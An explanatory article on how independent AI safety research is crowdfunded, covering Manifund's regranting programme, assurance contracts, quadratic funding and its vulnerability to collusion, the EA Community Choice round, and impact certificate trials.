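# Crowdfunding of independent AI safety and AI research

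## What is crowdfunded AI research, and who else pays for such work?

Crowdfunding in AI research means paying for a specific project through a public appeal that anyone can contribute to. Most of these projects concern AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The people who run them mostly work alone or in small groups, and they usually ask for between a few hundred dollars and a few tens of thousands. Manifund, an American charity, has the fullest public record of this crowdfunding. Its website publishes funding requests along with the comments and donations they receive.

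In November 2024, for example, Iván Arcuschin Moreno and Jett Janiak asked for $11,000 on Manifund to fund one month of research. Each would receive a $5,000 stipend for living expenses and $500 for computing. They planned to study "chain of thought", the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, which does not always reflect how the model reached the answer. Both already had places in MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. MATS would pay them once it began, but nobody was paying for the month before. Their proposal, *Mechanistic interpretability research for unfaithful chain of thought 1 month*, included a plan for each week and a paragraph on how the project might fail.

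Anyone could have contributed, but Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, provided the whole sum. He was acting as a regrantor, meaning someone given a budget of other people's money to grant on their own judgement. Nanda had taught both applicants and manages their mentor, Arthur Conmy. The applicants and Nanda all disclosed the connection, and Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, approved the grant.

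The pair had built a detector for unfaithful reasoning that scored 81% in early tests, but they had to change their plan for the month when they found that the dataset behind it did not carry over to models trained to follow instructions. They wrote a new dataset of paired questions, such as "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile?" and "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?" A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, even if its reasoning for each answer looks sensible. That dataset became the core of a longer paper by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which found unfaithful reasoning on realistic prompts that were not designed to produce it.

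### What "independent" means, and what the money buys

People use "independent" in two senses. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* uses it for work outside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. That includes university groups with salaries and buildings. In crowdfunding, the word usually has the narrower meaning that no employer pays for the work. Independent researchers in this sense can still work with people at the labs. For example, Conmy, a DeepMind engineer, mentored the chain-of-thought project in a personal capacity.

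Living costs are often the largest item. An independent theorist who published *Research Agenda* in September 2025 estimated that a full year would cost $40,000, in a country where living is cheap and for work that needs little computing. Other researchers ask for no wages or living costs. In 2026, a master's student in Singapore sought $5,000 on Manifund for *Does the chain of thought actually drive the answer* and offered to start with $800. The budget includes $600 for a second person to label transcripts, $1,400 for about 400 hours on a rented graphics processor and $2,300 for access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

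Travel is another common request. The public giving record of Ryan Kidd, a MATS co-founder and Manifund regrantor, includes $502 to help a researcher get from China to a conference, $900 for a student to present at a machine-learning meeting and $600 for a poster in Tokyo. Many appeals raise nothing, or nothing for a long time. Reamond Lopez's *Veritas* sought $15,000 for a computer to run safety tests and had raised $0 with 28 days left.

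### Four ways for a small gift to reach research

Someone with $200 to give can pick a project personally or leave the choice to somebody else.

In crowdfunding proper, donors give to a named project and are responsible for judging it, which is demanding. To back the Singapore student, a donor has to form some view of whether a statistical method for auditing a model's reasoning is any good, or trust a commenter who has one.

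A gift to an organisation's annual appeal goes to a team, whose staff decide how to spend it. The AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a remote programme in which newcomers join research projects under more experienced leads. In one appeal, it told donors that the first $126,000 would cover organisers' salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, and that money beyond that, up to $180,000, would let it plan further ahead.

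A pooled fund collects money from many donors, and its managers choose the grants. Donors judge the managers and may never hear of the projects. The best-known example in this field is the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant was roughly $35,000, about what an independent researcher needs for several months to a year.

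Finally, a donor can give to a regrantor's budget. Kidd's page on Manifund has a donate button for this, with a warning that the donor cannot withdraw the money afterwards. Kidd's account shows only three such gifts in more than three years, of $100, $1,000 and $10,000, apart from tips of a few dollars. Manifund now pitches regranting mainly at people who give $50,000 a year or more, so although small donors can give this way, few do.

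Organisations that run appeals often add matching, in which one funder promises to give in proportion to what others give. For example, Manifund publicised a match for Mox, a venue for AI events and shared offices. An anonymous donor would match donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, if Mox raised at least $50,000.

A larger match in 2023 shows how such offers can overstate what a gift adds to the field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in the field, promised $2 for every $1 that the public gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million over six months. A $100 gift therefore sent $300 to the fund. But Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote, in the announcement by the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio. The gift therefore probably added only $100 to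 the field and moved $200 within it. Moving the $200 was still useful if the fund chose grants better than Open Philanthropy did.

Because matching funds were capped, EA Funds underestimated how much it needed from donors. It wanted $6 million for the six months, expected $720,000 in gifts and estimated that another $1.27 million would close the gap. But a 2:1 match on those two sums would have come to nearly $4 million, which was above the cap, so donors would have had to give about $1.78 million on top of the expected $720,000.

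### How the practice grew

Public fundraising for AI safety is older than any of these websites. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied on donations for years and ran regular fundraising drives. Its supporters left the choice of research to the institute. EA Funds, which began in 2017 within the effective altruism movement (which tries to use evidence to do the most good with money and time), made it easy to give to a pooled fund instead. By 2022 its four funds together were moving over $35 million a year, across animal welfare and global health as well as AI.

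In the same year, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, tried regranting on a large scale. It aimed to give away from $100 million to more than $1 billion a year. FTX collapsed that November, ending the funding.

Manifund took shape after the Future Fund collapsed. Its parent, the prediction-market site Manifold, had set up a charity in 2022 with $500,000 from the Future Fund so that users could turn their play money into donations. In early 2023 Chen and a colleague, Rachel Weinberg, built the first version of the Manifund website in two weeks for a small round of forecasting grants. That May they met an anonymous donor who had liked the Future Fund's regranting and was ready to give about $1.5 million to continue it.

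Crowdfunding began almost as an afterthought at Manifund, which said in its review of 2023 that it had opened its site to public proposals to give regrantors more to choose from. To its surprise, about forty individuals with no earlier connection to the organisation gave $95,000 to projects they found there. That was less than 5% of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent out that year.

### The large funders

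Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, dominates the field. Its money has come mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but other donors gave over $200 million across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, was for $160 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another large donor, giving partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments also fund this work. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million by the time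 it named its first 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project.

According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, its 13 regrantors granted a total of $2 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed about 175 times as much that year.

### Why small projects fall outside their reach

With that much money about, it isn't obvious why two researchers should have to post a public request for $11,000.

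Part of the answer is the staff time needed to investigate grants. Coefficient Giving says that staff time now limits what it can do more than anything else does. It recently approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Suppose that grant took one person all 12 days, and that a $10,000 request takes one day. In the same 12 days, that person could approve $120,000 of small requests, about an eightieth as much. Small grants would have to do far more good per dollar to justify the hours. Manifund replies that professionals need not do this work, because a part-time regrantor who already knows the applicant can skip most of the investigation. It argues that such a regrantor's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a full-time grantmaker's last $100,000. That seems plausible for a case like Nanda's, but Manifund was raising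 money for regranting when it made the argument, and it supports the claim with a list of successes rather than a comparison with full-time grantmakers' results.

Some funders also set a minimum grant size. Grants from the Alignment Project in 2025 ran from £50,000 to £1 million, by UK AISI's account, so nearly every request described above would have been too small. A willing funder may also decide too late. Manifund's *Find funding fast* notes that some AI safety funders take months to decide. Even the Long-Term Future Fund, which existed partly for small requests, had a median response time of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. That could have been too slow for Arcuschin and Janiak, who wanted money for a single month that was about to start.

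American donors cannot deduct a gift to an individual researcher from their taxes, and foundations also find it simpler to pay organisations. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives tax-deductible gifts for a project that is not itself a charity and passes the money on. Manifund does this for the projects on its site. Funds can also have a fiscal sponsor. The Long-Term Future Fund was not itself a charity, so a gift to it was legally a gift to its sponsor, Effective Ventures.

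Concerns about reputation are harder to document because funders seldom publish their reasons for rejecting applications. One hint is that when EA Funds and Open Philanthropy stopped sharing staff in 2023, EA Funds listed a lower risk of either organisation's actions harming the other among the benefits. A foundation that worries about a respectable partner has at least as much reason to worry about an unknown person with an odd idea. Kidd's grants include $6,500 for a musical about AI safety and $5,000 for PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, though it is unknown whether any large funder had turned them down. Unfashionable ideas face a similar problem. *Research Agenda* describes work on models of the world that people could read like computer code. The theorist doing this work thinks that funders have become too focused on language models, and expected only the Long-Term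 Future Fund to pay for it.

The loss of FTX's money made these problems worse for a while, as more applicants turned to the remaining funders. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund expected to be $640,000 a month short of what it needed for projects it thought worth funding, even with the match. By 2026, the large funders had far more to give, and new fortunes from AI companies were expected to add more. Attention, rather than money, was then in short supply.

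Large funders can be more open to small projects than they seem. In late 2024 Austin Chen wrote a post recommending small projects that needed donors, including the consultancy Arb's yearly overview of AI safety research. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the foundation planned to give the overview $5,000, and that the project could have applied to one of its open calls. But the employee had learned of the project from Chen's post, and by then other donors had already given about $10,000.

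## How does a donation reach a researcher through Manifund?

Every appeal on Manifund starts with a public proposal, which anyone can post. The applicant fills in a form about the project's goals, budget, team and likely causes of failure, then sets a funding goal, a deadline and a minimum total for pledges. Once the proposal is up, the applicant signs a grant agreement and donors can start to pledge. If pledges reach the minimum before the deadline, Manifund pays out the money, subject to a final check. Otherwise, the pledges lapse.

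Applicants therefore sign a contract for money that they may never get. In August 2026, a rural women's organisation in Cameroon signed a Manifund *Grant Agreement* stating that Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the site, "has not yet decided to give this grant". The clause reflects the legal status of donations, which become gifts to the charity as soon as donors add money to their Manifund accounts. When donors later choose a project, they are only suggesting a use for the money, according to the charity's *Process for selecting grantees*. American donors can deduct their gifts because the charity has the final say over them. If a pledge lapses, the money probably stays with the charity instead of going back to the donor's bank, and the donor can suggest another project.

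Manifund finally checks whether the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits its mission. It can refuse a grant for any reason, but promises to defer strongly to its regrantors' judgement. It has few staff to do more than that. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the equivalent of two full-time staff, and 144 grants in 2025. After approval, the money appears in the recipient's Manifund account, ready to withdraw.

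These steps can happen quickly. On 31 March 2026, the recipient and Austin Chen both signed a copy of Manifund's *Grant Agreement* for Seer, a software library for interpretability work with AI agents. Manifund's public record of the regranting programme, *Where regrantors give*, lists Neel Nanda's $719 grant for Seer under April. The project description attached to the agreement is one line long, and the questions about goals, budget, team and risks are blank. For a grant this small, Nanda's opinion of the work seems to have taken the place of a full application.

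Recipients have to get written consent before they change a project substantially, and they must return whatever they don't spend. Manifund can also ask for a progress report every six months and a final report at the end.

### Fees, taxes and what Manifund won't fund

Manifund takes 5% of donations to cover its costs. In *Ways to give*, it argues that charging a fee tests its usefulness better than raising operating funds separately would, because if its work isn't worth 5% to donors, it should find that out and stop.

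For many American donors, Manifund's fee is worth paying because the tax deduction is worth much more. If a donor who can deduct charitable gifts and pays tax at 30% gives $1,000 through Manifund, the gift costs $700 after tax and the researcher receives $950 after the fee. If the donor sent $700 directly, the researcher would receive $700. Donors outside the United States don't get this advantage, so for them the fee mostly pays for paperwork and a public page. The researcher may owe income tax on the grant, and Manifund doesn't add anything to cover it.

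Any project that benefits the public can apply, within the limits that American law sets for charities. Recipients can't use the money to support or oppose a candidate for office, to encourage lawbreaking or to enrich themselves improperly. Manifold for Charity says that almost all its agreements include a clause forbidding attempts to influence legislation. It removes the clause in rare cases and keeps its total lobbying under the legal cap. The two agreements from 2026 described above have no separate clause on legislation, only a general ban on anything inconsistent with the charity's tax status.

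Companies can also receive money, after extra checks. For sums of $100,000 or more, Manifund thinks loans and investments suit companies better than grants. Its general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account for further use. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which works through Manifund, lent $400,000 to the software research group Ink & Switch.

### Why donors pledge on condition

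Economists call a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people join in an assurance contract. Suppose that a researcher needs $20,000 for a four-month study and sets that as the minimum. If pledges stand at $19,000 when the deadline passes, she gets nothing and the donors have lost nothing. If they stand at $21,000, she gets the whole amount, including the $1,000 above the minimum. (If Manifund's 5% comes out of that sum, $19,950 reaches her. To be sure of $20,000 in hand, she should have set the minimum a little above $21,000.)

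The condition matters most early on. Someone with $500 to give might visit the page when only $3,000 has come in. An unconditional gift would probably go to a study that never gets finished, so a sensible donor would hold back. If everyone reasoned this way, the study could go unfunded even if forty people would each gladly give $500. With a minimum in place, each can pledge without guessing what the others will do.

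But a donor who expects the others to fund the appeal can keep the $500 and read the results for free. In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises that if the appeal misses its target, everyone who pledged will receive a bonus.

With a 5% bonus, a $500 pledge earns $25 if too few people join. If the pledge completes the total, the donor gets a study that she values at more than $500. She does better by pledging in both cases. The word "dominant" in the name comes from game theory, where a dominant strategy is one that gives the best result whatever other people do. The argument is strongest when the project needs every possible donor, because otherwise someone who knows that the others have pledged enough can get the study without pledging.

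If the scheme works as intended, the appeal succeeds and nobody collects a bonus. If it fails after raising $19,000, the organiser owes $950 in bonuses. A researcher asking strangers for living costs is unlikely to have that to spare, so a richer backer would have to provide the money. Manifund lists these contracts among the funding methods it has tried, but its standard procedure has no bonus.

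A minimum is also easy to get around. An hour before the deadline, the researcher with $19,000 could pledge the last $1,000 herself. She would then receive $20,000, including her own $1,000, and the other donors would have funded a study that was supposed to be impossible on $19,000. That may do no harm if she can cover the gap from her savings. If she can't, the donors may end up paying for an unfinished study, which they relied on the minimum to prevent. Because pledges are public, donors could notice this, but not if she asks a friend to pledge for her.

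Applicants choose their own minimums, and a low one makes it less likely that they get nothing. But if the researcher had set a minimum of $2,000 for her $20,000 study, the first few donors would again be risking their money on a study that might never happen. A low minimum makes sense when it would pay for a smaller piece of work. For the 2024 edition of Arb's overview of AI safety research, Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic version and $17,000 for a fuller one, with a polished report for policymakers. Even when an appeal reaches its target, donors still depend on the researcher to do the work. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson recounts that Leech's appeal raised more than $17,000 but the polished report never got made. The surplus went towards the next year's edition.

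### How regranting works

A single backer with enough money can meet a project's funding minimum alone, as Nanda did for the $11,000 chain-of-thought project, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for other donors. Regranting gives more people enough money to do this.

When the programme began in 2023, the anonymous donor's $1.5 million and some smaller grants funded budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 for each of 14 regrantors. The programme started small compared with the FTX Future Fund, which by Manifund's account had distributed about $100 million in six months. Within a week of the launch, 15 more people had applied for budgets and Manifund had taken on two of them, according to its *What we're funding week 1*.

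Manifund chooses most regrantors itself. Donors can also nominate people or add to the budget of someone they trust, but they can't veto a regrantor's grants. Choosing the regrantors is therefore the main decision, and the first choices drew criticism. One commenter on the launch announcement objected that Rachel Weinberg, who had little grantmaking experience and was in a relationship with Chen, had received $50,000 to give away. Chen replied that they had recently married, and that each had a $50,000 budget mainly to test the website as real users. Others suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 would be enough for a test. Chen disagreed, saying that $10,000 would fund only one grant, covering a month or two of someone's salary.

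Manifund announced that it had raised $2.25 million for 2025 and named the year's first ten regrantors, each with a budget of at least $100,000. By then it had published its criteria for choosing them. It looks for people who have spotted good projects early, can spend at least five hours a month on the work, and know places or subjects that other funders miss. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers, because they might have found the money elsewhere. But it made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and rarely considers grants under $200,000.

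Regrantors can decide in days because they already have the money and don't need anyone else to agree. At the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, several managers scored each proposal, and the fund funded those with a high enough average. A commenter who had served there called this overkill for many small grants, though they preferred to make grants as part of a team. Regrantors also don't have to wait for applications. They can approach someone whose work they like and write the proposal for them. In 2023, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025, it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation when it had to.

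The disadvantage is that regrantors don't have to convince anyone else. They may even fund their own projects, although Manifund examines those more closely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spent $250,000 of his budget on a publication the centre was starting. Richardson thought the spending was reasonable but made poor use of the programme, since a donor who wanted to support the centre could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected to the grant being listed among the less suitable ones, partly because the publication was only two weeks old.

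Manifund's main safeguard is publicity. For each grant, it publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. It refers applicants who need privacy to other funders. Early commenters worried about the effect on recipients. One thought that a grant for medical expenses should have been private, and another pointed out that publicity affects people with rare names more, because they are much easier to find through an internet search. Chen wanted almost everything to be public but gave a 30% chance that Manifund would change its approach within a year.

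Public information about the grants is sometimes incomplete. Some recipients sign their agreements elsewhere so that they can stay anonymous on the site. Leopold Aschenbrenner granted $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of AI models, based on a proposal that gave almost no details because they were confidential. Some grants in the record of the programme's largest recipients have no stated reasons, including one of $30,000.

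At the start, Chen worried most that regrantors would be slow to spend, and in the first weeks they were. That problem has largely gone away. Between spring 2025 and summer 2026, regrantors used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. By July 2026, the programme had given 331 grants to 201 projects since it began, totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,400 per grant on average. In late November the total was $5.64 million, a little under a third of the $18 million Manifund had sent to projects by all routes.

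### Asking AI company staff to pay

Many of Manifund's regrantors have worked at AI companies. They knew the research well but, according to Manifund's 2026 fundraising appeal, had little money of their own to give. Now that some of them have more, Manifund wants them to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. It would act as fiscal sponsor and handle the payments, as it did in a trial with Leo Gao's programme of very small grants.

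Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for the year, enough to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 newer ones $50,000 each, with $1 million left over. With $2 million, it would run a programme like the previous year's, with 10 to 15 people starting at $100,000 each. Manifund's later post *Who we'd like as regrantors* instead proposed giving 34 people $50,000 each from the $2 million, though not all of them had agreed to take part. The post listed six of them as company staff: Nanda at Google DeepMind and five people at Anthropic. Manifund acknowledged that people in their position might not need its money, but it didn't say how much of each budget they would have to cover themselves.

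Anyone with at least $50,000 to give can also join as a regrantor and fund the whole budget themselves, though the term normally implies giving away someone else's money. Manifund mostly handles administration for these donors. Many wealthy Americans keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which usually pay out only to registered charities. Manifund can take money from one of these funds and pass it on to a researcher with no employer.

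Money from company staff increases total funding for AI safety only if they wouldn't have given it to the field anyway. The same condition applied to Open Philanthropy's match in 2023.

These regrantors may also lack independence, because some of the research that needs funding is about the companies they work for. Someone at Anthropic might hesitate to fund a harsh audit of Anthropic's models, and the auditor might hesitate to ask them for money. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work with money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Manifund accepts the risk because it thinks company staff have been among its best judges of research.

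## How can many people decide together where a shared pool of money goes?

A regrantor decides alone, but Manifund and others have also tried letting dozens or hundreds of people divide one pool of money, hoping that a crowd would know about good work that grantmakers miss. This requires a way to combine their preferences. Giving everyone one vote ignores how much people care, so someone whose career began with a project counts no more than someone who vaguely likes it. If influence depends on how much people give, the richest donor can outweigh everyone else.

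### The quadratic rule

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rule that falls between the two, now usually called quadratic funding. People give to whichever projects they like, and a sponsor tops up the gifts. To work out what a project should receive in total, the sponsor takes the square root of each gift, adds the roots together and squares the sum:

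total = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + √gift₃ + …)²

Suppose nine people give $100 each. The square root of 100 is 10, so the roots add up to 90, and the project receives 90 squared, or $8,100. The donors gave $900 of that, and the sponsor pays the other $7,200. If one person gives $900 instead, the root is 30, and 30 squared is $900, so the sponsor adds nothing.

The quadratic rule is meant to counter free-riding. Suppose nine people would all benefit from a study. A donor who thinks only of herself stops giving once another dollar of research is worth less than a dollar to her, even though it would also help the other eight, so the study ends up too small. Under the quadratic rule, when all nine have given $100, one more dollar from any of them raises the total by about $9. She keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only a ninth of a dollar to her. If the other eight do the same, the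 last dollar spent on the study is worth exactly a dollar to the whole group, so the study is the right size.

The gifts don't have to be equal for this to work. A donor's extra dollar raises the total by the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, divided by the square root of her own gift. She stops giving when the value to her of another dollar of research, in dollars, equals her own root's share of that sum. The donors' shares always add up to one, so together they value the last dollar of research at one dollar. Matching at a fixed rate, such as a dollar for every dollar, lacks this property because it multiplies every gift by the same factor however many people benefit.

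No sponsor can promise to pay whatever amount the formula produces, so Buterin and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with a limited budget pay a fixed fraction of the top-up. If that fraction is a tenth, the nine $100 gifts would attract $720 instead of $7,200. Every project with many donors then gets too little, but by roughly the same factor, so the money is still divided among them in about the right proportions.

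Pasquini's *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examined quadratic funding on Gitcoin, a site that uses it to fund open-source software. Donors tended to spread small gifts over many projects, which is expensive for the sponsor, and they used up the matching money early in each round. Pasquini also found that projects often backed each other, which might be ordinary friendliness or a way of getting more out of the pool.

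### Fake donors and real friends

The rule is easy to cheat if nobody checks who the donors are. Someone with $900 can open nine accounts and give $100 from each. This raises the project's total from $900 to $8,100, and if the project is her own, she gains $7,200.

Paying only a fraction of the top-up makes this less profitable but doesn't stop it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that when the sponsor pays a tenth, a cheat needs more than ten identities to profit. Their calculation leaves out the part of their own formula that lets the project keep most of the original gifts. With that part included, two identities are enough. $900 split between two accounts becomes $990, and split among nine it becomes $1,620.

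The same weakness affects voting systems that weight votes by the square root of each person's holdings. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) tested this weakness on 50 real proposals in organisations whose members vote with cryptocurrency tokens. An attacker who split tokens among many accounts could take control with a tiny fraction of the money that honest voters held. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes Gitcoin's defence, which requires users to link social media accounts and put up some tokens before their gifts count in full. This makes fake accounts more expensive but doesn't stop real people from colluding.

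Two organisers can raise the squared sums of both their projects simply by splitting their gifts. Suppose each has $100 to give. If each gives it all to their own project, each project's squared sum is 100. If each gives $50 to each project instead, each project's squared sum is 200, and neither organiser has spent more. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives the same gain for pairs of voters in a cryptocurrency funding programme, where colluding multiplies each voter's power by the square root of two.

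Buterin and colleagues thought that greed would break up many such deals. In their example, 100 people put in $1,000 each, receive $1 million between them and share it equally. A member who secretly gives nothing would see her payout fall from $10,000 to $9,801 but would save $1,000, so she'd be $801 better off. This incentive to cheat gives some protection against a cartel of strangers, but much less in a community of friends who like each other's projects. Buterin and colleagues concede that the rule aims to strengthen communities but works best when their members don't already have strong ties.

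### EA Community Choice

In August 2024, Manifund tried quadratic funding in the effective altruism community. An anonymous donor gave $200,000 for projects that help people take part in the movement. Half was for participants to direct, and half was a matching pool. Manifund tried this because a few grantmakers made most of the movement's funding decisions, and it suspected that they missed things ordinary members knew.

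Everyone who signed up could claim $100, plus another $100 for each of seven kinds of involvement, such as pledging a tenth of their income to charity, organising a local group or working full-time for an effective altruism organisation. The most involved participants had $800 each. According to one latecomer, the money ran out within hours. People could also add their own money, which was matched too. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants, 79 grants and a total of $978,000. That total is far more than the donor supplied, probably because some projects had raised money on the site before or after the round.

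Manifund's version of the rule was slightly different. In the original, the squared sum is the project's total funding, so the match is the squared sum minus the gifts. Manifund announced that the match itself would be proportional to the squared sum. The effect is easiest to see with three projects that have each raised $900 and share a pool of $5,400.

| Gifts to the project | Match under the original rule, scaled to fit the pool | Match under Manifund's rule |
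|---|---:|---:|
| Nine of $100 | $4,800 | $4,050 |
| Two of $450 | $600 | $900 |
| One of $900 | $0 | $450 |

The change made little difference to a project with fifty donors, but it meant that a project with one donor got a match, even if that donor ran the project. Manifund allowed people to give to their own projects as long as they disclosed it in a comment.

*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) had already studied a variant that distributes only the matching pool. The individual gifts are held back and perhaps added to the pool for later rounds. Manifund paid out both the gifts and the matching funds.

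A more serious departure from the original theory was that participants were mostly spending money they couldn't keep. In the theory, people's gifts reveal how much they value a project because they could have spent the money on something else. Someone with $600 that can only go to charity will give away all $600, however good the projects are. A commenter on *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* raised this as one possible reason to doubt Manifund's claim that the method was "theoretically optimal".

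Sharing a fixed pool can also reward donors for giving in a way that doesn't reflect their preferences. Manifund's discussion thread included advice to divide one's money in proportion to how effective one thinks each project is, but one reader found a counterexample. In it, three people have $1 each. One gives to project B and another to project C. The third likes A and B equally and thinks C is useless. If she splits her dollar between A and B, those two projects together get 77% of the matching money. If she gives the whole dollar to B, B alone gets 80%. She therefore does better by giving only to B, which somebody else already supports, even though she likes A just as much.

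The reply was that the error is small if each project receives only a small part of the pool, but one project ultimately received a quarter of it.

Manifund didn't try very hard to prevent cheating. It relied mainly on what people said about themselves, with quick checks that they existed. It noted that all giving was public and that nobody could withdraw the money for personal use, and it expected people in the community to generally behave well. One commenter worried that honest people might trade small gifts without realising that this distorts the match, since exchanging favours is normal elsewhere. Another thought such trades were basically fine if each person also cared somewhat about the other's charity. Buterin and colleagues had considered letting people pay to move money away from projects they thought harmful, but Manifund leaned against this because it feared quarrels.

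### Where the matching money went

Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account paid out $99,230 to 54 projects. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, received the most, $24,628. Act I, a study of several AI models and people talking together, was second with $14,830, though people argued over whether it qualified. Two animal welfare groups, Connect For Animals and the New Roots Institute, received $14,216 and $10,071. These four received 64% of the pool. Half of the projects received less than $500 each, and a plan for four forecasting meetups in Washington received $26.

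Quadratic funding produces gaps like this even when support is only moderately uneven. Lightcone's match was about fifty times that of the median project, but if every gift had been the same size, Lightcone would have needed only about seven times as many donors to get it. Small AI safety projects did poorly. Apart from Act I, ten projects plainly concerned with AI safety shared about $4,100, of which $1,501 went to MATS, the training programme.

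Some participants took a lot of care over small sums. Sasha Cooper received $600 and shared the decisions with a partner who had signed up too late. They spent three "date nights" on it. Each separately marked the proposals yes, no or maybe, and then they compared notes. A project that one of them thought outstanding got more than the rest, and one that they both thought outstanding got $100. Cooper's giving record also shows several $10 gifts. The couple spread the money widely mainly because another visible supporter seemed to help a small project more than another $10 would. Manifund's rule also favored this approach, since a $10 gift adds about a third as much to the sum of square roots as a $100 gift does.

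They looked for concrete plans and a track record, which could be just several months of effort. Cooper gave little weight to diagrams of how a project would eventually change the world, because anyone can draw one. Cooper also found the animal welfare proposals more convincing than the AI ones, and wondered whether the better AI projects had already found money elsewhere. Both disliked seeing people fund themselves. Cooper said that most participants with projects in the round gave themselves nothing, but a handful gave themselves everything. Cooper thought the round was valuable mostly for the information in people's choices, and people's gifts to themselves didn't provide any.

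Another participant, who gave from an existing Manifund balance, was surprised by how much wanting to encourage people influenced their decisions. They sometimes made small grants partly to show volunteers far from San Francisco and London that others had noticed their work. That may be a good use of $50, but it makes the totals harder to interpret as a ranking of projects.

### How impact certificates work

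In a funding round like Community Choice, people lose nothing by choosing badly. Impact certificates are meant to give them something to lose. Someone with a project sells shares in the credit for its results and uses the money to pay for the work. When the work is finished, a final funder judges how much good it did and buys the certificate at a price based on that judgment.

For example, a researcher might sell half the credit for a study to investors for $10,000. If a final funder later pays $40,000 for the whole certificate, the researcher and the investors get $20,000 each, which doubles the investors' money. If the study proves worthless, the investors lose their $10,000. They therefore have a reason to look for promising work and help it along, while the final funder only has to judge results, which is easier than predicting them.

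Investors on Manifund can only give their gains to charity, not spend them, which makes the gains less tempting. The risk of loss also discourages harmful projects no more than useless ones, because an investor who puts in $10,000 loses the same $10,000 in either case.

Manifund built its website in 2023 for a forecasting round that tested certificates. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, acted as final funder, and 20 projects shared $30,000 in prizes. In a discussion of the results on the blog, one commenter left out a stake that didn't reflect an outside investor's judgement and estimated that investors had put in about $26,000 for results that Alexander's side valued at $21,000 to $31,000. On those figures, investors as a group roughly broke even.

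Manifund's review of 2023 called certificates its most exciting project but listed several reasons they were hard to run. The market needs three kinds of people at once, and final funders are the hardest to find because most donors want to pay for things that haven't happened yet. Good investors are also scarce, since they need the same skills as grantmakers. In one unsuccessful trial, Manifund invited entrants in Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes, to sell shares in their winnings, but none of the five essays that took part won.

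### The ACX Grants market

The larger trial was part of ACX Grants 2024, Alexander's programme for science and charity projects. Alexander and a team of judges gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and applicants who didn't get a grant could offer certificates to investors. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* explains that Alexander left a few projects unfunded as a test for the market. But most of the obviously good projects had already been funded, so investors were left with the harder cases.

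Five final funders agreed to look at the results in 2025: the next ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and two other EA Funds programmes. They promised to value a finished project as if it were a new application that was certain to succeed. According to Manifund, investors spent about $50,000 to bring 12 projects up to their minimum funding. At the prices they paid, all the credit for those projects was worth about $200,000, so investors had bought roughly a quarter of it. To break even, they needed the final funders to value the 12 projects at around $200,000 in total.

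Few investors came forward on their own, so halfway through, Manifund offered people $500 each to invest and accepted 24 of 26 applicants. The donor Anton Makiievskyi paid for these budgets and gave one participant another $5,000 after reading his comments. This group directed about $17,000, roughly a third of what the projects raised.

Manifund was very happy with the $500 investors, who questioned applicants closely and left thoughtful comments. The investors rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average. But most projects needed more than $500, so investors had to find partners, and few used the chat channel Manifund set up for this. Some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and others disliked being asked to think about profit at all. Most of what went well would have gone just as well if Manifund had given the same people $500 each to donate.

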